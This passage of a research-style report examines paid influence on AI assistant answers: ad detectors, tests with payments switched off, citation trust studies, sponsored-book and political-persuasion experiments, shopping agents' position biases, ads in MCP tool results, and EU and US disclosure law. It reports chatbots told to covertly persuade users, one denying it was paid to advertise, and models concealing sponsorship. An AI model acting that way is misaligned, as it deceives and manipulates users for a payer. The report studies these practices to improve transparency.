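A higher overlap would not prove bias either. A large headphone maker has good reasons to advertise on headphone questions, and its specifications are useful sources for the answers. AI Mode's higher rate could come partly from longer lists of sources, which give every company more chances to appear.

For AI Mode, SE Ranking compared advertisers with non-advertising websites of similar strength, incoming links and visibility in ordinary search. Answers cited the advertisers no more often than the others. This is better evidence than the 88%, because it estimates what would have happened without the ads. But the result is an average over 2,930 advertisers, so the effect of a few private deals might not show, and similar link counts do not guarantee that two sites have equally useful pages.

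All these counts would also miss the paid influence in the example of the five headphone reviews. There, the manufacturer pays to promote a magazine's review, so the answer cites the magazine, and a count of advertisers' own websites would show no overlap.

An advertiser could run a stronger test by dividing its products at random into two groups, advertising only one group, and asking the assistant about both. Random division makes the unadvertised products a fair comparison, and the advertiser knows which ones it paid to advertise. SE Ranking had part of what this test requires because it ran 48 ChatGPT ads over roughly two weeks, which brought 1,263 clicks. It reported traffic and sign-ups, but not whether ChatGPT cited its website more often.

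*GEOHunter* used the same idea to study promotion on the web. Its researchers invented a company and bought two articles about it from a vendor, because they could be sure an article was paid for only if they had ordered it themselves. They then traced the accounts that published the articles. An auditor can check whether something openly on sale has hidden benefits by buying it, but cannot buy an arrangement that an operator offers only to selected partners.

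### Looking for advertising in the text

Another approach is to search the wording of the answer, rather than its sources, for signs of advertising. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) tests how well software does this when advertisers try to avoid detection.

The researchers trained seven detectors on a public collection of 44,727 answers from Copilot, Perplexity and two other AI search services. Language models had inserted ads into 13,996 of them. To test the detectors, the researchers had models rewrite the ads in four styles. An ad could be overt, with open praise, or covert, with the product slipped in as one option among several. It could also appeal to emotions or give reasons such as price and battery life. Both the models that had written the training ads and newer ones did the rewriting.

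The table gives the share of ads that five of the detectors caught. The last two columns are for ads by the newer models.

| Detector | Ads like those in training | Overt and emotional | Covert and rational |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, labelling each token | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| BERT, labelling each token | 98.3% | 99.1% | 90.5% |
| ModernBERT, comparing pairs of sentences | 97.7% | 99.2% | 80.8% |
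| MiniLM, comparing pairs of sentences | 93.8% | 93.2% | 62.7% |
| Random forest, using single words | 91.4% | 71.1% | 43.0% |

The change of style barely reduced the best detector's performance, but the lightweight random forest missed more than half of the covert, rational ads. That is a problem for ad blockers, which should ideally be light enough to run on a phone. Heineking and colleagues also found that even the best detector had trouble marking exactly where an ad began and ended, which a blocker must do to remove the ad without damaging the answer.

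Even the best detector would give mostly false warnings if hidden ads were rare. It wrongly flagged about 10 of the 4,316 test answers without ads, or 0.2%. If one answer in a thousand contained a hidden ad, then among 100,000 answers the detector would find about 99 of the 100 ads but also flag roughly 220 answers without ads. More than two thirds of its warnings would be false.

These detectors cannot detect biased selection of sources, for a more basic reason. In the experiment, a model added a promotional passage to a finished answer, so each ad was extra text for a detector to find. When payment instead decides which reviews the assistant reads, the answer contains no added passage, so training cannot help a detector that examines only the answer. Heineking and colleagues plan to test answers in which advertisers influence the wording throughout, but those tests would not cover the choice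 of sources.

### Switching the payment off

Only the operator can directly compare the same system with and without payment. A test could work as follows:

1. The operator draws a random sample of real questions and keeps the index, the model and each user's settings fixed.
2. It runs the retrieval step twice for each question, once as usual and once with every payment set to zero.
3. It compares the two sets of pages. If they are identical and in the same order, payment did not affect that answer through retrieval.
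4. Where they differ, it generates several answers from each set and compares the citations and recommendations.

The second step removes all payments at once because one advertiser's bid can hide the effect of another's. The third step compares lists of pages, which takes far less computation than generating answers and shows where to look.

Suppose that payment changes the retrieved pages for 2% of questions and raises the chance of recommending a product on those questions from 10% to 55%. Averaged over all questions, the rise is only 0.9 percentage points. If the overall rate without payment were 20%, someone sampling questions at random would need about 31,500 answers in each arm to detect the rise, even if they had an unpaid arm for comparison. The operator knows which questions changed, so it could test only those and detect the rise with roughly 16 answers in each arm.

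Some influences are harder to remove than a bid or a system prompt instruction to favour a sponsor. The ranking software may have learned from past clicks, including clicks that a page received because someone had paid to promote it. Setting today's payment to zero would leave that advantage in place. To find every such influence, an inspector would need to know what goes into the ranking. Strauss and colleagues recommended in 2024 that companies disclose to regulators how any bidding works inside retrieval.

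An operator could also leave a payment out of its own test, by mistake or on purpose, so an outside inspector would need to see the code and the contracts. That access depends on the law or the company's consent. An inspector who had it could easily check OpenAI's statement that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. If the statement is true, switching off the advertising system and keeping everything else fixed should leave the retrieved pages and the rest of the model's context unchanged for every question in the sample.

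## How people and shopping agents respond to citations and sponsorship labels

An inspector could learn whether a payment changed an answer if they could remove the payment and compare the results, but a buyer sees only the answer, its links and perhaps a sponsorship label. The links and label protect buyers only if buyers notice them and act on what they find.

### Trust in answers with random citations

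In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and the researchers cut them to three sentences. They randomly assigned each person to see zero, one or five numbered citations. Some people saw citations to pages that Google returned for the text of the answer, while others saw citations to pages found for earlier participants' questions.

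Trust scores averaged 7.73 for answers without citations, 8.10 for answers with one and 8.17 for answers with five. The difference between one and five could be due to chance, so a single link seems to account for most of the increase. People trusted answers with citations more even though none of the links had shaped an answer. The software looked for pages only after GPT-4 had finished writing, so even the relevant citations were unfaithful.

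The paper's summary also says that trust rose even when the citations were random, but the evidence for this is weaker. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with no citations. Random citations scored 0.27 points lower than relevant ones, which leaves a gain of about 0.13. With roughly 870 answers in the random group, the margin of error is about ±0.2 points, and probably more because each person rated ten answers. It is safer to conclude that random citations did not noticeably lower trust compared with no citations.

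Participants could see a citation's web address by hovering over its number. They did so for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or 9.8%. The researchers did not record whether anyone read the cited pages.

People gave lower ratings to the answers they checked. The paper describes this as a decrease in trust when participants checked, but the researchers randomized only the number and relevance of the citations, and participants chose whether to check. They may have checked because they already doubted the answer, as the researchers' own theory predicts, or they may have lost trust after seeing the address. Telling a random half of the participants to check would separate the two explanations.

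Seeing an irrelevant address did not seem to make people more suspicious of later answers. Their ratings of the next three did not fall significantly, but with so few checks the study could easily have missed a small drop.

### How often people open the links

People rarely open the sources cited in AI answers. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tracked the browsing of 900 US adults for the Pew Research Center in March 2025. Only about 1% of visits to a results page with an AI Overview led to a click on a source cited in the overview. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because the researchers counted only the first three sources and didn't collect the overviews until April, by which time some sources may have changed.

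People also clicked fewer ordinary results when an overview appeared (8% of visits, compared with 15% without one). That could reflect the kinds of questions that trigger overviews, but a randomized experiment also found that overviews reduced visits to outside websites. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) hid overviews from a randomly chosen group of their 1,065 participants in the United States. Among searches that triggered an overview, 72% led to no outside website when the overview was visible, compared with 54% when it was hidden. People without overviews were just as satisfied with their searches. In July Agarwal (2026) presented updated results with slightly larger effects.

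The experiment suggests that overviews replace some of the browsing in which a buyer might have found a critical review, though it does not report clicks on citations separately. Influence over the assistant's choice of sources then matters more, because the buyer is less likely to see other sources.

The evidence on ChatGPT is thinner. MarTech's *Almost no one is clicking on ChatGPT links* describes a leaked OpenAI file in which ChatGPT displayed links to one top-performing page 610,775 times and users clicked 4,238 times, or 0.69%. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes a British survey for a publishers' association in which one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links. Both figures can be right, because someone who opens one link in a hundred can truthfully say they click through.

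Most ChatGPT answers have no links to open. The analytics company Similarweb estimated that 6.8% of ChatGPT's answers to US desktop users carried citations in May 2026, according to Search Engine Journal. The share was 22.6% for travel, which suggests that links are more common where people have something to buy.

Low click rates matter partly because an assistant writes a new answer for each user, so a buyer who catches a bad citation may help nobody else. By contrast, all readers of a newspaper article see the same text, so one reader's complaint can lead to a correction that protects the others.

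### Choosing a sponsored book

The largest experiment on paid influence in chatbots, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), measured both what people chose and what they noticed. In it, 2,012 regular e-book readers picked a book, which they expected to receive, from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. They used either a search page or a chatbot running one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

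The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the displayed books to be "sponsored". On the search page, two of every ten results were sponsored and moved to the top. In the chat, the model searched the catalogue and received the five best matches, with one identified as sponsored. Depending on the condition, it then either put that book first with a neutral description or followed an instruction to persuade the participant to choose it.

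Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books the system had favoured. "Detection accuracy" is the share of the books a participant named that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
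| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, model told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Placement alone had little effect. People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time, and the rate on the search page was not significantly higher. The rate in the chat with placement alone was significantly above 20%, but not significantly higher than on the search page. Almost nobody identified the promoted books in either condition.

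Persuasion had a much larger effect. The models wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others and almost always praised it more warmly. They also added warnings about the other books or described them flatly, but they rarely made outright false claims. People were most likely to choose the sponsored book when the model played down the alternatives. The researchers did not control these tactics separately, so this is only a correlation.

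Participants could then keep their book or take a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book in each condition, with no significant difference between conditions. Most people took the dollar even though the books cost $7.40 on average, so few can have cared much about their choice, though Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models had created real conviction. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let people decide again, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion conditions and by 3.2 points in the chat with placement alone. On the search page, the change was too small to be significant.

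The rate of sponsored choices was 5.7 points lower with labels. This difference could be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with a reduction of about 12 points, so labels may still have an effect. The labelled group took part about two weeks after the unlabelled one, which makes the comparison less reliable than one within a single experiment. The detection score probably understates how many people saw the labels, since someone who saw them but considered the chatbot fair would have scored zero.

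The experiment did not test citations. The chatbot described books from a catalogue, and the researchers asked participants not to look up the books online, so the results cannot show whether a link to an independent review would have weakened the persuasion.

The study also did not test paid retrieval. The sponsored book was one of five the search had already found, so sponsorship changed the order or the wording but never removed a competing book. The weak effect of placement is little evidence of what would happen if a payment kept a critical review out of the model's context.

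### Ads that pass for references

In an older experiment, *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) had 179 people use a chatbot for tasks such as planning meals and drafting a cover letter. One group saw no ads. For the others, the model worked a product into any answer where it was remotely relevant, and some of these people also saw a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of the answer.

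About half of the people who received the "Sponsored" link did not notice it, and only three or four clicked on it. The link showed which products the chatbot had advertised and why. About 18 people instead asked the chatbot about the ads or told it to stop. Asking was not always reliable, as one participant reported that the chatbot denied being paid to advertise.

Between 67% and 88% of the participants who saw ads noticed products or brands in the answers, but fewer recognised them as advertising. Some thought the chatbot had named well-known companies because they were popular. Participants rated GPT-4o's answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than its answers without ads.

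Some participants in the ad experiment mistook the advertisers' links for references, and one wrote that the chatbot "seemed to pull information from credible sources". Only seven people clicked on any link in the answers, but the confusion could still benefit an advertiser, because the experiment by Ding and colleagues suggests that a link can raise trust even if nobody opens it.

These results come from groups of about 30 people and from models that are now old. People who saw the label had less trust in the chatbot as a whole, but the label did not reliably show them which part of an answer was an ad.

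### Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do

A more detailed disclosure worked better in an experiment on political persuasion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular position with facts and evidence, and to hide that it was trying to persuade them. Everyone used the same chatbot, and only the disclosure around it varied. People rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

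| Disclosure | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| A label for AI-generated content | 13.1 points |
| The same label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The third group saw a card that quoted the position the chatbot would defend, the method it would use and the instruction to conceal its purpose. The card roughly halved how much the chatbot persuaded people. Those who saw it argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative. They did not leave early, and they wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no disclosure.

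The AI label failed even though 98% of the people who saw it remembered it. They learned almost nothing new from it, since nearly everyone in the group without a label also knew they were talking to an AI.

That explanation does not fit the results for books. The "Sponsored" labels and the warning gave people new information, yet 55.5% still chose a sponsored book. If those disclosures had halved the effect of persuasion, as the card did, the rate would have been about 41%, well outside the margin of error.

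Salvi and colleagues suspect that participants saw the label as a fact about the book and did not apply it to the chatbot's arguments. A shopper who reads "Sponsored" knows that someone paid, but may not realise that the chatbot described the other four books flatly for the same reason. The card in the political experiment revealed the chatbot's method as well as its aim, so people could recognise the method when the chatbot used it. The card combined several pieces of information, so the experiment cannot show which mattered.

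The tasks also differed, in that people often have opinions about policy and reasons to defend them, while someone looking for a new novel may have no favourite among five unfamiliar titles. Ignoring the label could be sensible, because the sponsored book was a random choice from five good matches and on average suited the reader as well as the others did. A label might matter more for a washing machine, or for a sponsored product that was clearly worse. Nobody has yet compared the two kinds of disclosure on the same shopping task.

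The card would also need different content to expose paid retrieval. In the headphones example, nobody tells the model to persuade anyone, so an operator could publish the model's full instructions without mentioning the manufacturer.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that even where instructions exist, such a disclosure depends on what the operator reports. They add that its effect may fade as people get used to it.

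### How shopping agents treat labels

Some people now let AI agents compare products for them, so software may see a sponsorship label before a person does. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop to test how agents choose. Each page showed eight products of one kind, such as staplers or toothpaste, in two rows of four. An agent looked at the page and bought one product for a customer who had given no particular requirements.

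The researchers created 500 versions of the page for each of eight kinds of product. They shuffled the products, varied their prices and ratings, and added tags such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" at random. They then estimated how each feature affected the choice with a standard statistical model:

$$P(j) = \frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8} e^{U_k}}$$

Here $P(j)$ is the probability that the agent buys product *j*, and $U_j$ is the product's score, which adds up the effects of its position, tags, price, rating and number of reviews. The ratio of the purchase probabilities of two products on the same page therefore depends only on the difference between their scores.

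All three agents were less likely to buy a product tagged "Sponsored" and more likely to buy one tagged "Overall Pick". The researchers assigned the tags at random, so the tags themselves caused the difference. A sponsorship label had made little difference to people choosing books, but the two experiments are too different to compare the sizes of the effects.

An agent's distrust of sponsored products may not protect its user. The platform decides which product gets the "Overall Pick" badge, and an agent cannot tell from the badge whether the choice was independent. A platform that let payment influence the badge would gain more from agents than one that labelled its ads honestly.

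A platform could also sell better positions on the page without labeling them as sponsored. Being in the top row added 1.224 to a product's score for Claude Sonnet 4, so this agent was about $e^{1.224} = 3.4$ times as likely to buy a product there as an identical one directly below it. The ratio was 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling the agents to ignore position did not significantly reduce the effect, and a strong effect remained when they received a plain list of product data instead of a picture of the page.

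Among the shopping agents, GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first column, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the middle two. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash shifted its bias from the bottom row to the top. These models are all from 2025 and current ones may have different biases, so a seller or auditor would have to test each new version.

An operator can also influence how an agent treats sponsorship. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Wadi and Ma in which agents penalised sponsored items less when the system prompt said the agents worked for a booking platform.

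### What agents actually receive

An agent can penalize a sponsored item only if it can tell the item is sponsored. In November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues examined the ads that real online tools return to agents. Agents commonly reach such tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a model to call outside software, and the result of each call goes into the model's context.

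The researchers found 101,363 public MCP servers that answered without a password. They read the tools' descriptions and sent test questions to the tools that looked safe. Only 579 servers, or 0.57%, showed evidence of advertising, and 226 of them returned ads in response to the test questions. The ads suited the question. Repeating it produced nearly the same ads, while changing the topic or adding an intention to buy produced substantially different ones.

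The labelling was poor. The researchers looked for five kinds of disclosure in 6,499 ads.

| Disclosure | Share of ads |
|---|---|
| Names the advertiser | 30.0% |
| States the commercial relationship | 28.7% |
| Carries an explicit sponsored label | 9.3% |
| Is separate from ordinary results | 6.5% |
| Explains why the ad was selected | 5.5% |
| None of these | 42.2% |

An agent that reliably avoided anything marked "Sponsored" would therefore fail to avoid about nine in ten of these ads. Honest labelling could also cost a tool's operator money if agents then recommended the product less often.

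These tools put commercial material into a model's context, which Strauss and his co-authors warned about in 2024. But the tool's operator earns the money, and the company behind the assistant may not know about it. Many of the ads are affiliate links on results that the tool might have returned anyway. The researchers could clearly identify only 197 ads, on nine servers, as paid insertions by the operator. In those cases, payment can change which results the agent receives and in what order.

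The study could not confirm who had paid for each ad. It covered only public servers, so it may have missed much of the advertising. It also examined only the tool's response, and a model may drop a label when it writes its answer. In the flight-booking experiments, some models concealed sponsorship when their instructions favoured a sponsor.

About 65% of the links hid their destination, most often behind a redirect on the tool operator's own website. If an assistant cited such a link, the buyer would see the tool operator's address but no sign of the shop it led to or of any commission on the sale.

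## Rules and designs for disclosing payment behind a source

Most ads that reach AI agents through online tools are unlabelled, although European and American regulators have told search engines for years to disclose paid results. Those regulators had lists of links in mind, but an assistant reads the list itself and shows the user a single answer, so it is not always clear which rules apply.

### The European ban on undisclosed paid ranking

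The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) comes closest to prohibiting secret payment for retrieval. Its Annex I lists practices that are always unfair. Under point 11a, a business that gives consumers search results must clearly disclose any advertisement among them and any payment made specifically to rank products higher. The EU added this point later through the Modernisation Directive, which a report published by the Council of the European Union summarises. According to *Rules regarding the ranking of search results*, a guide by the Dutch regulator, the Authority for Consumers and Markets, it is always misleading to hide a paid position or disclose it unclearly.

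For practices outside Annex I, a regulator generally has to show that the practice could lead consumers to a decision they would not otherwise have made, which resembles a comparison with the unpaid baseline. Under point 11a, the regulator only has to show that someone paid for a higher position and that the business did not clearly disclose the payment. This removes the hardest part of the proof, but the regulator still has to find the payment.

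The directive defines ranking as the relative prominence given to products, "irrespective of the technological means used". An answer that recommends one pair of headphones ahead of another seems to fit that definition. The five-review example is less certain, because the manufacturer pays to move a review in a list that only the model reads. A regulator could argue that the payment bought the headphones a better place in the answer. The operator could reply that the ban covers only the ranking of products in results that consumers see. There appears to be no published decision on this point, or on any AI answer under point 11a.

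Point 11 of the same annex, on advertorials, prohibits using editorial content to promote a product without making clear that a trader paid for it. *Editorial content* (Recent developments in European Consumer Law, 2021) explains this rule in discussing a case about *Grazia* magazine. The manufacturer and the news site therefore have to disclose the payment in the article. It is much less clear that an assistant summarising the article has to repeat the notice.

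### What the Digital Services Act adds

The Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 EU law, places extra duties on search engines and online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT joined this group on 31 August 2026, when the European Commission classed it as a "very large online search engine". The extra duties already apply to Google's search engine, but OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with them (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, 2026).

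Two of the most useful duties apply to online platforms, which spread content supplied by their users, but not to search engines. In the text published by the Council of the European Union (2022), Article 26 requires platforms to label each ad when they show it and to name the advertiser and whoever paid for it. Article 27 requires them to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations. The law firm Freshfields confirms that Article 27 does not apply to search engines, even very large ones.

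It therefore matters whether ChatGPT is only a search engine. The Commission calls it a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that it is also partly an online platform, because users can create custom versions of it for others. If the Commission agreed, Articles 26 and 27 might cover at least that part of the service.

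| Rule | What it requires | Position of ChatGPT in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Point 11a of the consumer directive | Disclosure of payment for a higher ranking | Probably covered, but untested for payments that affect only retrieval |
| DSA, Articles 26 and 27 | Ad labels and an explanation of recommendations | Covered only if it counts as an online platform |
| DSA, Article 39 | A public archive of ads | Covered from January 2027 |
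| DSA, Articles 37 and 40 | Independent audits and access to data | Covered from January 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Telling people that they are dealing with an AI | Covered since August 2026 |

The archive must show each ad, the advertiser, the payer, the dates, any targeting of particular groups and the number of people reached, and keep this information for a year after the ad last appears. OpenAI places ads partly by using "context hints", which are advertisers' descriptions of the conversations that suit their products. In *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) wants the archive to include these hints, but expects OpenAI to argue that they target conversations rather than groups of people. Even a complete archive of ads would not show which answers a payment changed. An operator that did not consider paid retrieval to be advertising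 might leave it out.

Access to data is more promising. The Commission and national regulators can demand the data they need to check compliance with the DSA. EU Law Analysis (2026) notes that very large services must also explain their algorithms to regulators, and the law's wording includes how companies test those algorithms. But regulators may use this data only to enforce the DSA, so if they found an undisclosed payment, they could not simply use the data in a case under the consumer directive.

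Approved researchers can also request internal data if they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and study "systemic risks" such as harm to fundamental rights. A company has 15 days to object that a request would expose trade secrets, and must then propose another way to provide the information. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) argues that these risks include how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources, because this affects which publishers people see. It reports that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this route to study whether Google's AI Overviews harm media pluralism. Researchers studying paid retrieval would probably have to argue that it also poses a systemic risk, since the DSA does not name it as one.

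### American guidance and the AI Act

In 2002, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) wrote that users could reasonably expect a search engine to rank results impartially, so one that inserted paid results might deceive them unless it disclosed this clearly. ClickZ's *The FTC and Disclosure, Part 1* quotes the passage. The same reasoning fits an assistant whose users expect it to choose sources on merit.

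In 2013 the FTC told seven general and 17 specialised search engines in writing that paid results should be clearly distinguishable, whatever form search takes in future. It recommended putting the label directly in front of the ad or in the upper left corner of a block of ads, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Updates Guidance to Search Engine Industry*. The law firm Ifrah Law explains that a voice assistant should read the disclosure aloud, at a volume and pace ordinary listeners can follow. The voice advice is the nearest precedent for a chatbot, because a spoken answer has no separate space for ads.

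These letters are guidance on the general US ban on deceptive practices, not a separate law, and no public FTC case seems to have applied them to the retrieval behind an AI answer. A company's own promises may matter more. If an operator told users that payment did not influence its answers and then sold placement in retrieval, the FTC could pursue it for the false statement.

Yahoo once let advertisers pay to be included in its search index and disclosed this only through an "about this page" link, eWeek reported. A consumer group found a bigger problem with three tools that combined results from several search engines. All three removed the disclosures that the original engines had supplied. An AI assistant can drop disclosures in the same way when it summarises pages and tool results.

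Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system. A provider can meet this duty without disclosing any payment it receives. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found in an experiment that such a notice did not reduce persuasion. They suggest the EU's rules on political advertising as a better model, because those rules require ads to name their sponsors and, where personal data determine who sees them, to explain the main criteria. The political advertising rules do not cover chatbots.

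### What the 2024 submission asked for

In their submission to the Commission, Strauss and colleagues asked for disclosure to three audiences. Users should see a prominent list of any paid sources the retrieval system used. The public should learn whether payment affects a system's rankings or text and, where possible, the general weight of each ranking factor. Regulators should be able to inspect how any bidding inside the system works.

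They also wanted companies to report, in their annual reports or under existing EU duties, on payments that affect a model's training data, its context, its answers or the links it shows. They wanted limits on the amount of advertising and rules on its quality as well.

The DSA now partly provides the inspection they wanted, at least for the largest services. But no rule clearly requires an assistant to mark a paid source in its citations. Disclosing general ranking weights would not fill this gap, because even a small payment can determine which review the model reads.

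Strauss and colleagues consider ranking software explainable, but when a neural network scores pages, even the operator may not know why a page scored 0.70 for relevance. The effect of payment is easier to explain, because if the software adds 0.12 for a bid, the operator can record that number without explaining the other 0.70.

### A payment field in each citation

Qiu and Mei set three practical requirements for trustworthy commercial influence. People must be able to identify it, estimate its effect, and discount or reverse it. The simplest way to meet the first requirement is to store payment information with every retrieved document and show it in the citation. For review D, which the manufacturer's bid lifts from fourth place to third, the record might look like this:

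| Field | Review D |
|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.70 |
| Added by payment | 0.12 |
| Payer | The headphone manufacturer |
| Position with and without payments | 3rd and 4th |
| In the context without payments | No |

The citation could then read: "The manufacturer paid to promote this review. Without payments, the assistant would not have read it." The second sentence matters because some payments don't affect whether the assistant reads a source. If the manufacturer added 0.12 to review A, which already ranks first, A would be a paid source, but the assistant would have read it anyway.

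The operator's software, rather than the model, should attach the notice. The field also needs a value for "unknown", because a blank field could easily suggest that nobody paid when the tool or website supplied no payment information.

This design costs little to run, since the ranking software must already have the bid. The larger cost is lost revenue, because some advertisers would pay less for a labeled place. Users have to trust the operator to record its own deals and trust publishers to report advertorials and commissions. The field shows a payment for a page that the answer cites, but it does not show the critical review C, which that payment removed.

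Some payments are not tied to a particular document. Qiu and Mei point out that an agent may choose between booking services such as Expedia and Booking.com before it retrieves anything, and that the choice can exclude every option the other service offers. An operator that accepted money for that choice would have to label the booking service as well as the sources. They also imagine an industry association paying to make a whole category, such as electric cars, more prominent without naming a brand, which a label on one source would not reveal.

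### A list of pages read or rejected

An operator could also publish every page the model read, including those the answer does not cite. OpenAI already gives developers such a list, so showing it to everyone would take almost no extra work. If the list included payment fields, it would expose a promoted page that influenced the answer but was not cited. Users would have to trust that the list is complete.

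It would still omit C, because the model never read it. To reveal C, the operator would have to list the pages that narrowly missed the cut-off and show where each would have ranked without payments. A buyer could then open C and learn about the discomfort. Few buyers would look through dozens of pages, but a publisher could check whether paid sources kept displacing its reviews.

Publishing those near misses could let a seller rewrite its page repeatedly and watch it approach the cut-off. An operator could limit this by showing buyers only the pages that payment displaced.

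### An unpaid answer for comparison

An operator could let users request the answer they would have received without paid influence. This comes closest to meeting Qiu and Mei's second and third requirements, because users could see what payment had changed and choose the unpaid version. However, they would have to trust the operator to remove all paid influence, including any instruction to favour a sponsor.

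Comparing results with and without payment could take little extra computing. If a bid affects only the final ranking, the software can sort the same pages again without it. It needs to write a second answer only when the pages or instructions differ. If payment changed them for 2% of questions, writing the second answers would add about 2% to the computing used to write answers. A bid that also affected the first stage of the search would require a second search.

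A single pair of answers could mislead the user, however, because a model's answers vary by chance. If the model recommends the headphones with probability $p_1$ in the paid version and $p_2$ in the unpaid one, the two answers disagree with probability

$$p_1(1-p_2) + p_2(1-p_1).$$

In the earlier example, where C criticises the headphones, the probability of a recommendation is 0.55 with payment and 0.10 without, so the two answers disagree 54% of the time. If payment had no effect and both probabilities were 0.30, they would still disagree 42% of the time, so a user who saw them disagree could conclude very little. Ten answers of each kind would show the difference more clearly, with five or six recommendations in the paid group and about one in the unpaid group, but would require generating twenty answers instead of two. Comparing the two lists of pages avoids most of this random variation.

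Influence that reaches the assistant through the web would still affect the unpaid answer. If the manufacturer rewrote its own page or bought an article on a news site, both versions would use the same material.

### Retrieval logs for independent auditors

Auditors could check all of this if operators kept a random sample of their retrieval records. Each record would need the search queries, the candidate pages with their relevance and payment scores, the model's instructions and the final answer. A list of 50 candidates at 200 bytes each would take about 10 kilobytes, or 10 gigabytes for a million questions. To rerun the system with payment switched off, an auditor would also need the text of the pages and the versions of the software, which would take much more space to save.

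Privacy will probably be a bigger problem than storage, because questions to an assistant can reveal a person's health, location or finances. Operators could remove names and let auditors work only on the operators' computers. Some questions would still identify people, so auditors might need to rely on shopping questions that contain no personal details.

With an audit, users would have to trust the auditor instead of the operator. Under the DSA, very large services choose their own auditors. Firms such as Deloitte and KPMG do many of these audits, and DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* warns that their experience in financial and sustainability reporting does not necessarily prepare them to judge how platforms work.

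Financial experience would help an auditor with one part of this task, comparing the payments in the retrieval logs with the operator's contracts and income. If the logs showed $2 million in payments for ranking but the accounts showed $5 million, the operator would have to explain the other $3 million. This check could catch a deal the operator had left out of its logs, which an engineer who saw only the logs might never notice.

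The table compares the four designs. It assumes that each one works as described and that operators report honestly.

| Influence | Payment field in citations | List of pages read | Unpaid answer | Audited logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bid raises a cited review | Yes | The page, but not the bid | Yes, with enough answers | Yes |
| A bid raises a page that is read but not cited | No | The page, but not the bid | Yes, with enough answers | Yes |
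| A bid pushes out a critical review | No | No | Yes, if the user sees both lists of pages | Yes |
| An instruction favours a sponsor | No | No | Yes, if the operator removes the instruction | Yes |
| A manufacturer buys an article on a news site | Only if the site reports it | The page, but not the payment | No | No |
| A manufacturer rewrites its own page | No | The page, but not its purpose | No | No |

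Audited logs cover the most routes for paid influence, but the public would have to wait for a report. A payment field informs buyers before they make a purchase. The two work best together, because an audit can test whether the fields are accurate. Neither covers money that never reaches the operator, so readers still depend on publishers to disclose their own interests.

### The case against heavy disclosure

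Search companies keep their ranking methods secret partly to prevent manipulation. Sellers already rewrite pages to suit AI systems, and publishing detailed scores would help them do it. The DSA recognises this concern and lets companies remove confidential information from public reports if they give regulators the full version.

This is a good argument against publishing relevance scores but a weak one against disclosing payments. A rival that learns who paid for review D can use that fact to raise its own page's ranking only by bidding too. Operators could publish the payer and the effect of the payment, and give the remaining scores only to auditors.

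The cost of disclosure is a stronger objection for small companies than for large ones. A company with a new assistant might have no staff to maintain logs or respond to auditors. However, the EU exempts services with fewer than 45 million users from the most expensive duties, and a payment field would require little from a company that sells no influence over its answers. A large operator that auctions places in its assistant's context already has most of the necessary records because it needs them to bill advertisers.

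Critics can also point out that readers ignore labels. In an FTC staff study described by Davis Wright Tremaine (2018), clearer labels on search ads and native ads (ads that resemble the content around them) reduced the time people spent looking at the ads by 21%. That drop was not accompanied by better recognition of the ads. Some participants thought any result promoting a business was an ad, even if nobody had paid for it. More labels could add to this confusion, especially if the same word covered a manufacturer's bid, a shop's commission and a licence fee the operator pays to a newspaper.

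Wording and design could solve part of the problem. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Clear and intuitive disclosures benefit consumers on online marketplaces* (2022) reports that presentation can significantly change how well notices about paid rankings work. A notice that names the payer and explains what the payment changed gives a buyer more to act on than the word "Sponsored". Journalists and rival manufacturers could also collect payment fields from thousands of answers, even if most buyers never read them.

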